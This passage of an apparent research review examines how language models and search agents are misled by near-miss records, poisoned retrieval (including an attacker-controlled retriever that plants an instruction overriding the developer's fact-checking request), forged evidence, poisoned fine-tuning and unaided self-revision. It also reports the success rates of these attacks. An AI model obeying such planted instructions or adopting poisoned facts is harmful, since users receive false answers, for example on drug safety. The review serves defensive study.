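A search agent can also go wrong by taking a fact that answers a slightly different question. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed one detail of each test question so that the answer was different, then added records that truthfully answered the changed version. One original question asked how many studio albums the singer Mercedes Sosa released from 2000 to 2009. An added record correctly gave the number for 2001 to 2009 as two, which is the wrong answer to the original question.

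Ten such records competed with the genuine results for the ten places on each page. Across three models and four sets of questions, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average. The largest drop on any one set was 17.3 points, for Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-weight model built for searching. Averaged over the four sets, Tongyi lost 8.9 points, GPT-5 mini 8.5 and Gemini 3 Flash only 0.3. On one set, Gemini's accuracy rose by 9.3 points, apparently because it sometimes used the nearby facts as clues.

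The agents gave the nearby answer to between 6% and 34% of the questions they had answered correctly without the records. This measure is similar to deference, which ranged from 61% to 98% when *DRNOISE* planted a single false document. The comparison is loose because the models and questions differ. Still, a careful reader is more likely to avoid being misled by a true record, because its wording shows that it answers another question.

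The difference between models may depend on which search results they open. In one set, added records appeared in the search results of every run examined. Tongyi opened at least one of these records in 74 of 100 runs, and Gemini did so in 2. Timing may also matter. Tongyi adopted the nearby answer in 15% of runs when the record appeared late in the search and in 9% when it appeared early, consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding about the last set of results.

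Variety among the records seems to have helped. Tongyi answered 49.5% of questions correctly when given ten records about the same altered question, and 73% when the ten records covered several altered questions. Comparing different versions may have let the model identify which detail to check.

Zhang and colleagues also told GPT-5 mini to keep the question's conditions fixed and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supported. With these instructions, it adopted the nearby answer in 14.3% of runs, down from 20.7%, but its accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%. In some runs, therefore, it must have avoided the nearby answer but given another wrong one.

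Zhang and colleagues describe the failure as misuse of evidence, but the agents in their experiment may also have missed evidence. Each added record takes the place of a genuine result, so an agent may never have seen the right page. Some of the records may also have been false. Human reviewers checked 40 altered questions and confirmed the nearby answer for 34 of them, although it was wrong for the original question in all 40 cases.

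An agent can detect the mismatch and still give a wrong answer. When asked for a compound's number in a chemical database, Tongyi found the figure 325.8 and correctly identified it as a molecular weight. It then searched for a compound with that weight and gave that compound's number, which was also wrong.

bigsnarfdude (2026), in *Good Science with Suppression*, an unreviewed report under a pseudonym, describes research agents that abandoned a valid part of a mathematical problem after another agent truthfully remarked that some values there caused numerical trouble and recommended looking elsewhere first. In one of three replications, an agent ran a test near the neglected region almost by accident, got a result that contradicted what the remark had implied, and began to explore the region fully.

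## Experiments on whether the model's own knowledge resists what it is shown

Someone who controls a model's search results can delete a correction from them, but not from the model's weights. Suppose the developer trains a new version of the assistant on text that includes the regulator's warning about Ostrivane. The new version could then answer correctly even if every page it retrieves praises the tablet, but only if it learned the warning in training and relies on that knowledge over the retrieved pages.

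In the deletion experiments, some recent Claude models answered from memory when a search failed. A false passage is a harder test of memory because it supplies a competing answer.

### Instructions to check the context

*DisarmRAG* first tested five older attacks that add false or manipulative passages to a collection. The models attacked were Qwen-Max, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1, answering questions from Natural Questions. The attacks succeeded 82.3% of the time on average when the system's standing instructions asked only for a short answer, but only 22.3% when the instructions told the model to check the passages for false information and use real-world knowledge. These instructions came from published papers and public code, so a developer might use them without thinking about attacks.

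Across the 15 combinations of attack and model in the paper's main results, the drop is slightly smaller, from 77% to 27%. Telling the model only to check the passages lowered the figure to 39%, and telling it only to use real-world knowledge lowered it to 43%. Some of the drop may come from removing the request for brevity, which the researchers think discourages the model from checking.

The models were fairly clearly drawing on parametric knowledge. In a later test, an older attack called GASLITE filled all five places in the search results with false passages, so nothing in the context could have corrected the model. In the theory section's formula, r was zero and the rate of false answers was δ0. Six models given strong instructions to check gave the attacker's answer to only 22–46% of the Natural Questions items. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the response contained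 the attacker's answer and not the right one, so the remaining responses include refusals as well as correct answers.

This protection depends on what the model knows. The models probably knew most of the answers to these familiar questions, but the main results include no closed-book scores to confirm this. GASLITE succeeded 48% of the time on average on HotpotQA and 30% on Natural Questions, as we would expect if the models knew the HotpotQA answers less well. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) cites earlier work in which a subject's prominence in the training data affected whether a model answered from its context or its memory.

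A model cannot check a new or obscure claim against facts it never learned. The instruction to use real-world knowledge could even lead a model to reject true information. The original assistant was trained before the Ostrivane warning and treats the tablet as safe, so it might reject the genuine warning as false if it retrieved it. An attack success rate does not measure these mistaken rejections, because it counts only the false passages a model accepts.

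### When the attacker also controls the retriever

The attack that gives *DisarmRAG* its name requires more control. The attacker supplies the retriever, which a developer might download from a public library of models, and can add documents to the collection, but cannot see the developer's instructions or alter the language model. For the questions the attacker chose, the search results contained false passages and an instruction that countered the developer's request to check those passages.

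The table compares this attack with GASLITE. Both faced the same strong instructions to check the context.

| Model | Natural Questions, false passages only | Natural Questions, retriever controlled | HotpotQA, false passages only | HotpotQA, retriever controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 46% | 94% | 58% | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 95% | 50% | 89% |
| QwQ | 27% | 93% | 44% | 85% |
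| GPT-OSS-120B | 22% | 91% | 30% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 23% | 82% | 48% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 31% | 80% | 56% | 89% |

Controlling the retriever restored the success rate to over 90% for four of the six models on Natural Questions. Across all three question sets and both versions of the retriever, the rates ranged from 65% to 95%.

The models saw fewer false passages under this attack, because the instruction took one of the five places, so more false material can't explain the higher success rate. The models also kept their knowledge, since the attacker didn't change their weights. They seem to have stopped using it because a retrieved document contained an instruction to do so.

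A developer would have trouble noticing the change, because the main retriever's scores on ordinary searches fell by at most about one percentage point when the attacker targeted a single question.

### Correcting a claim when asked, and passing over it during a task

A model can also fail to use its knowledge when nobody is attacking it. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 requests that each contain a false premise. One asks for a summary of Einstein's Nobel Prize acceptance speech for his theory of relativity, although he won the prize mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect. They gave eight models each request on its own and then as part of a routine task. The task version added background, such as a student writing a thesis, a required output format, and an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments.

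On their own, the false premises drew corrections 80–99% of the time. The researchers then counted how many of the premises that a model had corrected got past it in a task:

| Model | Corrected on its own | Corrected in a task | Share of corrections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 10% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 15% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 14% | 83% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92% | 17% | 81% |
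| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 51% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 52% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 68% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 99% | 80% | 19% |

These figures probably overstate how often a single request would go uncorrected. Chen and colleagues tried up to ten task versions of each premise and seem to have counted a correction as lost if the model missed the premise in even one version. They report that the median number of tries needed was one to four, depending on the model. Repeated tries inflate the rate, as they do in the best-of-ten figures for added sentences. A model that missed a premise in 20% of independent tries would miss it at least once in ten tries about 89% of the time. The order of the models may still be informative, because all of them were given the same test.

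The models were also partly following instructions. A user who asks for a summary and no comments may not want a note about the photoelectric effect. But a user who believes the premise doesn't know she needs a correction, and her instruction keeps the model from giving one.

### Evidence that the model registers the error

Chen and colleagues argue that the model recognizes the false claim internally but fails to act on it. Their evidence comes from Qwen3.5-9B and the 134 premises that it had corrected when they were presented alone but not when they appeared in a task.

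A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token. At the words of the false claim, these numbers were almost identical at every layer whether the claim appeared on its own or in a task, with a similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The researchers also measured how unexpected each word of the claim was, given the model's predictions. Claims that were more unexpected on their own were also more unexpected in a task (a correlation of 0.96). The researchers reason that if the task had made the model overlook the error, the words should have been less unexpected there.

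This shows that the task changed little about how the model processed the words, but not that the model had marked them as false. The same words would probably produce similar numbers in both conditions even if the claim were true. A correlation can also be high just because some premises contain rarer names than others. The researchers would need to compare false premises with true ones to settle this.

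Their intervention is more convincing. They averaged the difference between the model's internal states when it corrected a premise and when it complied. Adding this average to the model's states as it wrote raised the share of premises it corrected from 0% to 58.2%. In a smaller comparison, the share rose to 50% with the average difference and to 10% with a random change of the same kind. The adjustment was the same for every premise and carried no information about Einstein or any other subject, so the knowledge needed for the corrections was probably in the model already. The adjustment also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 78% to 61%.

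Other measurements suggest that the failure occurs before the later layers. In the early layers, the model gave the false claim only about 0.6 times as much attention when it complied as when it corrected the claim. By the middle layers, its internal states for complying and correcting were clearly separate. In later layers, it gave the claim at least twice as much attention when it complied as when it corrected it, but apparently too late to change the response.

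Adding an instruction to check facts recovered 20.5% of these corrections, a much weaker effect than such instructions had in the poisoning experiments. In those experiments, the model was answering a question, so checking the facts directly improved its answer. Here it had to interrupt a different task to make a correction, despite an instruction not to comment. Qwen had also already missed all 134 premises, so they were harder for it than average.

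A model that registers an error at first may stop doing so during a long exchange. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model's internal representation of a statement can change from non-factual to factual after a few turns, or from factual to non-factual. The changes mostly affected statements related to the conversation.

### Forged evidence that does not clash with known facts

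Whether a false passage overrides a model's memory depends partly on how well it is written. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) recounts how the findings changed. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages and found that models still tended to answer from memory. In 2024, Xie and colleagues found that models readily deferred to contrary evidence if it was coherent and convincing.

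In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' own knowledge resists entirely forged evidence. GPT-4.1 turned news articles into 4,800 false claims at three levels of difficulty. Easy claims openly contradict known facts, while hard ones subtly distort what the article reported. GPT-4.1 then invented supporting evidence and revised it until a reviewing model no longer objected or the rounds of revision reached a limit. The tested models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

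| Model | Claim | No evidence | First draft of the evidence | After three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Easy | 1.19 | 1.26 | 2.86 |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| Qwen-Turbo, reasoning on | Easy | 1.28 | 1.44 | 3.00 |
| Qwen-Turbo, reasoning on | Hard | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-Turbo, reasoning off | Easy | 1.38 | 1.55 | 2.37 |
| Qwen-Turbo, reasoning off | Hard | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

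First drafts of the evidence had little effect and sometimes made a model more sceptical. The revised evidence raised scores by 93.0% on average across the models. Percentage increases look large on a scale that starts at 1, but the change was still substantial. GPT-5's rating of hard claims rose by about two points out of a possible four, from disbelief to belief.

Easy claims test the model's own knowledge better than hard ones. Because the claims came from news articles, a model may never have known the facts that a hard claim distorts, but it had much more relevant knowledge for easy claims. GPT-5's average rating of easy claims stayed just below the midpoint of 3, and its ratings of easy health claims rose only to 2.34. The model's knowledge therefore seems to have partly protected it where it had any.

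Without such knowledge, a higher rating doesn't necessarily reflect a reasoning error, since human experts judged 89.5% of the forged evidence they examined to be credible. The ratings also measure a response to one prompt, not a stable belief.

Qwen-Turbo gives a cleaner test of reasoning than the pairs of models in Hu and colleagues' rumor experiment, because it is the same model with reasoning switched on or off. With reasoning on, it was slightly more sceptical of claims without evidence and considerably more trusting of claims with forged evidence. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads the model to favor a coherent account over its own knowledge. Their result fits that explanation but does not test it directly.

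The forged evidence also affected practical advice. On 800 requests for advice, such as whether to get vaccinated, GPT-5 changed 29% of its suggestions after reading it, and Qwen2.5-72B changed 37.6%. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

### Warning the model about the purpose of the evidence

To counter the forged evidence, Wan and colleagues had another model, the analyst, infer the deceptive purpose behind it and place a warning in front of it. The warnings lowered belief scores by 8.4% to 40.9% on average, depending on the models involved. They worked best when GPT-4.1, which had forged the evidence, was also the analyst. In that setup, GPT-5's rating of hard claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81, still well above the 1.94 it gave without any evidence. With Qwen2.5-72B as the analyst, the rating fell only to 3.51.

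The main results cover only forged evidence, so they do not show how much the warnings would reduce trust in honest evidence. That is a risk because the analyst's task assumes there is a deception to find. To show that intent is detectable, Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 classify evidence as directly supporting the claim, indirectly supporting it or opposing it. GPT-5 classified about 99% of the forged evidence as supporting. But a genuine liver study would also support the claim that Ostrivane can damage the liver, and recognizing which side a document supports is much easier than recognizing that it is forged. If the analyst treated the regulator's warning as deceptive too, the protection would suppress correcting evidence.

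### How long reading changes statements and actions

All these tests used short exchanges, but an assistant may read hundreds of pages in one session. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, questioned models before and after longer activities. In some, another model debated with them or tried to persuade them about safety questions and moral dilemmas over ten rounds. In others, the models read up to 80,000 words by political or historical authors, or researched the same subjects themselves.

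The researchers measured stated belief by having a model choose between two positions. To measure behavior, they gave it a practical task in which its choice of tool implied a position. The table shows how often stated belief and behavior changed for two of the models.

| Activity | GPT-5, stated belief | GPT-5, behavior | Claude Sonnet 4, stated belief | Claude Sonnet 4, behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
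| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion with information | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

The paper's main text reports that changes in behavior only partly agreed with changes in stated belief, which fits the numbers better than the abstract's description of the two as aligned. After doing research, five of the six models changed their behavior more often than their stated beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its stated position on 9.5% of questions and its behavior on 23.6%. A developer who only asked such a model for its opinion would miss most of the change. In conversations, stated beliefs changed within the first few rounds, while behavior kept changing after that.

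Some of these changes may be noise, since a model that chooses inconsistently would appear to have changed its behavior. The main results include no comparison with a model that answered twice with no activity in between. The noise is probably larger for tool choices, which depend on more than the model's position.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether the changes came from particular sentences. For Grok 4, they selected three conservative texts and ten political questions where reading the texts had changed the model's position in 90% of cases. When they masked the 200 sentences most relevant to each question, Grok still changed its position in 90% of cases. They conclude that the overall framing of a text mattered more than its specific information. However, showing Grok only the ten most relevant sentences still changed its position in 76.7% of cases, so either the framing or a few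 relevant sentences may be enough to change it. The percentages seem to rest on only 30 combinations of text and question, so small differences between them mean little.

This experiment shows that a long text can influence a model's position on a question without addressing that question directly. If the same is true of facts, filtering out the passages that mention a drug's safety might not stop the remaining text from influencing what the model says about it. The experiment doesn't show that falsehoods can override parametric knowledge, because political and moral questions often have no agreed answer and changing position after reading an argument can be reasonable.

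### Knowledge that is gone, and knowledge that the model does not use

A model starts each new session with its original knowledge, regardless of what it read in the last session, but further training changes its weights. Developers train existing models on newer text to keep them up to date, and someone who supplies part of that text could affect what the model knows in every later session.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, gave four small Qwen2.5 models further training on statements about 52 well-known facts. They varied the share of statements that gave a false answer, such as "ball" for the object that hockey players hit instead of "puck". To measure the model's preference, they compared the probabilities it gave to the two answers:

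preference = log p(right answer) − log p(false answer)

The result is positive if the model favors the right answer and negative if it favors the false one. They also recorded which answer the model wrote.

| Share of training statements that were false | False answers after training |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

The abstract gives a rate of over 55% whenever the share of false statements is 50% or more, but the detailed results show only about half that rate at a 50% share. The training set also covered only these facts. At a 10% share, the model read nine true statements for every false one, which may have protected it. A real update would mix a few false statements with a lot of unrelated text, and the experiment does not show what would happen then.

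The false answers mostly replaced correct ones. The share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25–35%, so a user would have seen no rise in uncertainty to warn them. The preference also tended to reverse suddenly after a long stable period. When every statement was false, the change appeared after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps.

Surprisingly, common facts shifted more than specialized ones. Familiarity seems to help a model resist a false passage in its context, but it may not help against further training. A source's credibility also seems to matter little in training. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on invented documents that supported a false fact. The models took up the fact about as strongly whether the documents were attributed to respected institutions, fictional ones or nobody. Direct repetition of the fact and consistency between the documents mattered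 more. In the experiments with search agents, by contrast, GPT-5.4 was less likely to adopt a false answer from an anonymous forum post than from an audit report.

It is hard to tell whether the right answers in Churina and colleagues' models were gone or merely outweighed. Replacing the retrained model's internal state at one layer with the original model's restored the preference for the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases, and the researchers describe the damage as partly reversible. But the original model still knew the answer, so the replacement state may have supplied it. Chen and colleagues' adjustment contained nothing about the particular premise, which makes it better evidence that the knowledge was still there.

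To test whether a model still knows a fact, researchers have to change the circumstances without supplying the fact. If the right answer returns, the model had it all along. Churina and colleagues came close to this by training models in English and then asking the same questions in Russian. Right answers became less common in both languages. In English the models tended to give the false answer instead, while in Russian they gave unclear answers more often. The false answers had therefore transferred only partly, but there was little sign that the right ones had survived intact. This doesn't prove that the knowledge was gone, because a different question might have brought it out.

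*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) gives a clearer case of a model not using knowledge it has. Four open-weight models sometimes gave an outdated answer, such as a former holder of a position, although the researchers could get them to state the newer one. Adding a date to the question brought out the newer fact in 61–81% of these cases. Similarly, a model trained on one regulator's notice about Ostrivane and years of articles calling the tablet safe might have learned the warning and still say the tablet is safe.

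Adding a date requires no new documents, so someone who controls the search results could not prevent it. But it is hard to know when an answer needs one. The researchers' automatic detector of such conflicts did little better than chance on new subjects, and they calculated the recovery rates only for cases where they already knew that the model had the newer fact.

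## Experiments on self-correction with and without an external check

If a model leaves out a fact it learned in training, it might recover that fact by reviewing its own answer. This is called intrinsic self-correction, and it doesn't depend on information that someone could delete from search results. Since 2023, researchers have measured how often it corrects wrong answers and how often it makes right answers wrong. They have also compared it with revision guided by an external check, such as running a program. These experiments use ordinary test questions, and nobody tries to mislead the model.

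### Early gains that relied on the answer key

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues re-examined methods that had reported large gains from having a model criticize and revise its own work. Two of the methods had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. The model stopped once its answer was right, so revision could correct wrong answers without any risk of changing right ones.

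Without the key, the gains disappeared. On CommonSenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% over two rounds with the key and fell to 41.8% without it. The model's judgment contributed little even to the gain with the key, since trying two of the four remaining options at random would have corrected half of the wrong answers, for a score of 75.8 + 24.2/2, or 87.9%.

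GPT-3.5's accuracy fell far less on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 75.9% to 74.7%. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-4-Turbo from 91.5% to 90.0%. GPT-4-Turbo was tested on only 200 of the problems, so it got just three fewer right.

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed research up to May 2024, sorting it by the source of the feedback, and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves in general tasks. Prompting alone did work in a few tasks that suited it unusually well, such as those whose answers split into parts that the model can check separately. Reliable outside feedback helped in a wider range of tasks. For instance, the CRITIC system corrects answers using a web search or code interpreter, but the survey lists it among the negative results when it has no tools.

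They also warned that revision looks more effective than it is when the first answer is not the best the system can produce. An assistant that answers the Ostrivane question from memory and then searches may correct itself, but it could have searched first. Huang and colleagues found an example in a constrained writing task, where revision had raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. A clearer initial prompt raised it to 81.8, and revising after that lowered it to 75.1.

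Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argued that the experiments had hidden a real ability to self-correct. They recommended a neutral prompt, because telling a model to find problems with its answer implies that there are some. In their example, a model correctly says that a snake in tall grass would be in a field, then switches to "tropical forest" when told to find problems. They also recommended a temperature of zero, which makes the model choose its most probable next token instead of sampling.

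With this method, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.92% to 76.00% or 76.49%, depending on whether it gave its verdict before or after its reasons, a gain of one or seven questions out of 1,221. The same version of the model had fallen to 41.8% in the earlier experiment, so the prompt and settings clearly matter, but improving them mostly kept the model from losing accuracy. Huang and colleagues had also tried a neutral prompt at zero temperature with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and both models still lost accuracy.

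### Where unaided revision helps now

More recent experiments have found larger gains, but only on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer and then revise at zero temperature. The biggest improvements came on SAT problems, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking a proposed set only requires substituting it into the formula.

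All five models improved on SAT. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. On average, revision removed about two thirds of the errors, and no model turned a correct answer into a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

Other tasks gave mixed results. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Haiku changed wrong answers to right ones on 12.75% of the questions and right answers to wrong ones on 13.25%. On BBEH questions with open answers, DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 35.3% to 47.0%. On multiple-choice questions from HLE, an expert-level exam, Haiku kept fewer than a quarter of its right answers but corrected enough wrong ones to raise its accuracy from 11% to 13.5%. Its initial accuracy was so low that it was probably replacing guesses with other guesses.

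A model can also revise its answers by default. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives one-word clues to a partner, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse.

Stav and colleagues asked two other models to rate how easily someone could check an answer in each BBEH subtask. The gains from revising were larger in the more checkable subtasks, with a correlation of 0.65, and subtasks such as recommending a film showed little or no gain. But the study compared revising, which takes two or three calls to the model, only with a single first answer. Using the extra calls differently might help more. In Huang and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, copies of GPT-3.5 that debated one another reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

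Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested many more models and found more harm from revision. He ran 29 open-weight models on GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim). Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

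Both losses and gains could be large. On Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7%, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 81.7% to 40.4%. Eleven models also revised the same BoolQ answers under five instructions, which ranged from urging them to keep the answer to urging them to change it. All five lowered average accuracy, but the neutral one lowered it least, so Liu and colleagues seem to be right that neutral wording is safer.

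The warning about weak first answers applies to some of the gains on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 17.4% to 43.0%, but the much older GPT-3.5 had scored about 76% on the same test with its first answers. The Llama model probably had too little room or prompting to work through the problems in its first answers. If so, part of its gain came from doing that work during revision.

Zhang also trained small classifiers, called gates, to decide whether to revise a first answer based on signals such as the model's confidence. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it always revised, and 86.0% with a gate. But on Corr2Cause, the gate for Qwen3-Coder-30B eliminated the entire 27.6-point gain from revision. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because he could not confirm that every gate was tested on questions separate from those used to build it. Training a gate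 also requires an answer key, so the decision to revise depends on outside information even if the revision does not.

### The arithmetic of repeated revision

The balance between repair and damage also determines what happens if a model keeps revising. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe this with two probabilities. A right answer stays right with probability a, and a wrong answer becomes right with probability b. If P(t−1) is the share of right answers before a round, the share after it is

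P(t) = aP(t−1) + b(1 − P(t−1)) = (a − b)P(t−1) + b

The first part counts the right answers that survive and the second counts the wrong ones that the model fixes. Accuracy settles at the value P* that a further round leaves unchanged. Setting P(t) and P(t−1) both equal to P* gives

P* = b / (1 − a + b)

Each round multiplies the distance from P* by a − b, so the starting accuracy does not affect the final value. It does determine whether revision helps, since a model improves if it starts below P* and gets worse if it starts above.

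Two cases with illustrative values both start from an accuracy of 0.80:

- With a = 0.90 and b = 0.20, the first round gives 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.76. Further rounds bring accuracy down towards 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67.
- With a = 0.98 and b = 0.50, the first round gives 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.88. Further rounds bring it up towards 0.50/0.52, or about 0.96.

In the first case, the model is twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but it starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones, so it spoils twice as many answers as it corrects.

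The formula assumes that nothing before the latest answer affects the next round, and that a and b stay the same in every round. To make the first assumption reasonable, the researchers showed each model only its latest answer. They then used a single round to predict five rounds of revision, and report a close fit across eight models and eight test sets.

The second assumption can fail when questions differ in difficulty. If b = 0.50, it might mean that every wrong answer has a 50% chance of being fixed in each round, or that the model always fixes half of the wrong answers and never fixes the rest. Suppose the model starts at an accuracy of 0.80 and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. Accuracy approaches 1 over repeated rounds if every wrong answer has the same chance of being fixed, but it reaches 0.90 after one round and stays there if half are never fixed.

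Recent results are enough to calculate a and b for actual models. The last column is a projection that applies the formula to a single measured round.

| Model and task | a | b | First answer | After one revision | Projected limit | Data from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 100% | 74% | 75.6% | 93.6% | 100% | Stav and colleagues |
| Mistral Large, SAT | 94% | 50% | 34.6% | 65.0% | 89% | Stav and colleagues |
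| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 62% | 20% | 35.0% | 34.5% | 34% | Stav and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 81% | 35% | 17.4% | 43.0% | 65% | Zhang |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 95% | 35% | 89.3% | 88.2% | 87% | Zhang |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a far smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. But the smaller model gained 25.5 points of accuracy while the larger one lost accuracy, because the larger model started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones. It corrected 122 answers and made 159 wrong. As first answers improve, a model revising without outside help has to be more selective about what it changes to avoid losing accuracy.

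A model that reconsiders without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones does even worse. Suppose that, each time it reconsiders a set of yes-or-no questions, it switches 10% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Then a = 0.90 and b = 0.10, and the limit is 0.10/0.20, or 50%, the same as random guessing. If a user repeatedly asks such a model whether it is sure, it will gradually lose any accuracy it had above chance.

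### What the external check contributes

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a survey that treats problem-solving as a statistical control process. It compares intrinsic and external feedback using results from three earlier papers. The table below adds where the external feedback came from.

| Task and model | First answer | Revised without outside feedback | Revised with outside feedback | Source of the outside feedback |
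|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% | Answer key |
| CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% | Answer key |
| Graph coloring, GPT-4 | 16% | 2% | 38% | Program that checks colorings |
| Blocksworld planning, GPT-4 | 40% | 55% | 87% | Program that checks plans |
| Code repair on APPS, GPT-4 | All had failed tests | 33.3% | 52.6% | Human programmers |

Results were better with external feedback in every row, but the rows measure different things. The first two rows, from Huang and colleagues, use an answer key that no deployed assistant would have. These rows mainly show how much accuracy a model loses by changing right answers.

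The next two rows come from *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024). In graph coloring, GPT-4 had to color the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a color. It proposed a coloring, checked it, and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. A simple program can check a coloring by looking at each connection, but in a separate test GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings. A model that rejects nearly all correct colorings will keep replacing them, which explains the fall from 16% to 2%.

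The program's verdicts raised accuracy to 38%, but GPT-4 seems to have made little use of them. Accuracy was 38% when the feedback was only that a coloring was wrong, 37% when it included the first error, and 34% when it included every error. The researchers then removed the feedback, asked the same question up to 15 times, and had the program pick out a correct answer if one appeared. This reached 40%, while a majority vote over 15 answers, without the program, reached 14%. So the program helped mostly by identifying correct answers when GPT-4 happened to produce them.

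GPT-4 was a better judge of solutions in Blocksworld, where the task is to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. It wrongly rejected about 15% of valid plans, and revising by itself raised its accuracy from 40% to 55%. With feedback from the program, accuracy was 60% when the feedback indicated only that a plan was wrong and 87% when it identified the first error. The survey's comparison uses the simpler feedback for graph coloring and the more detailed feedback for Blocksworld. If it used the simpler feedback for both, the program's advantage over GPT-4's own checking in Blocksworld would be 5 percentage points instead of 32.

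Every correction in the code-repair row had outside help. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) started with 40 programs by GPT-4 that had failed their tests, so GPT-4 had outside evidence that each was wrong. They compared the repairs GPT-4 made using its own explanation of the fault with those it made using a human programmer's. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers, and never expressed uncertainty. A model can therefore have evidence that its answer is wrong and still fail to find the mistake.

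Repairing a failed program doesn't always work better than writing a new one. On the same kind of problems, when GPT-4 wrote ten programs and tried to repair each failure once, it did about 5% better than when it only wrote new programs. When it wrote two programs and tried to repair each up to ten times, it did about 3% worse. Both methods were allowed the same number of programs and could use the tests.

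### Why a sum is easier to check than a side effect

A model can check a SAT answer without help because the question contains everything the check needs. The same is often true in mathematics, where a model can substitute its solution into the original equation. An interpreter can run the model's code and show what it does. These checks reveal consequences that the model had not worked out, without adding facts about the outside world.

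GPT-4's failure with graph coloring shows that a model can fail to correct itself even when its answers are checkable in principle. Stechly and colleagues also tested a version of Blocksworld with the same structure but disguised names for the actions and conditions. In this version, GPT-4 rejected 100 of 103 valid plans, and its accuracy fell from 4% to zero when it checked its own work. It seems to have relied on familiar wording to follow the rules. The models that did well on SAT in 2026 are newer, which may explain part of the difference, but none of these experiments gave old and new models the same puzzles.

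Whether Ostrivane damages the liver is a different kind of question, because neither the model nor a program can work out the answer from the user's message. Someone had to observe patients to find out, and the model has to get the result from its weights or from a document. It can check whether an answer is consistent with other things it knows, but "safe for six months" and "unsafe after three months" are both consistent with everything it knew before the warning.

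Tools that run programs don't remove this limit. Cai and colleagues note that such a tool gives firm evidence only about what someone has put in a form it can execute, so errors shift to places where the program doesn't match the user's question. An assistant could correctly calculate that six months of daily tablets comes to about 180 tablets, but that wouldn't show whether the user should take them. Tests of code have a similar weakness because they cover only the cases their author thought of.

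A search can check a factual claim, but it depends on other people's records, and a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence of an error than a failed test. A program that gives the wrong output for a valid test has a fault, but a search that finds no liver warning may have missed one.

### Whether reflection adds information

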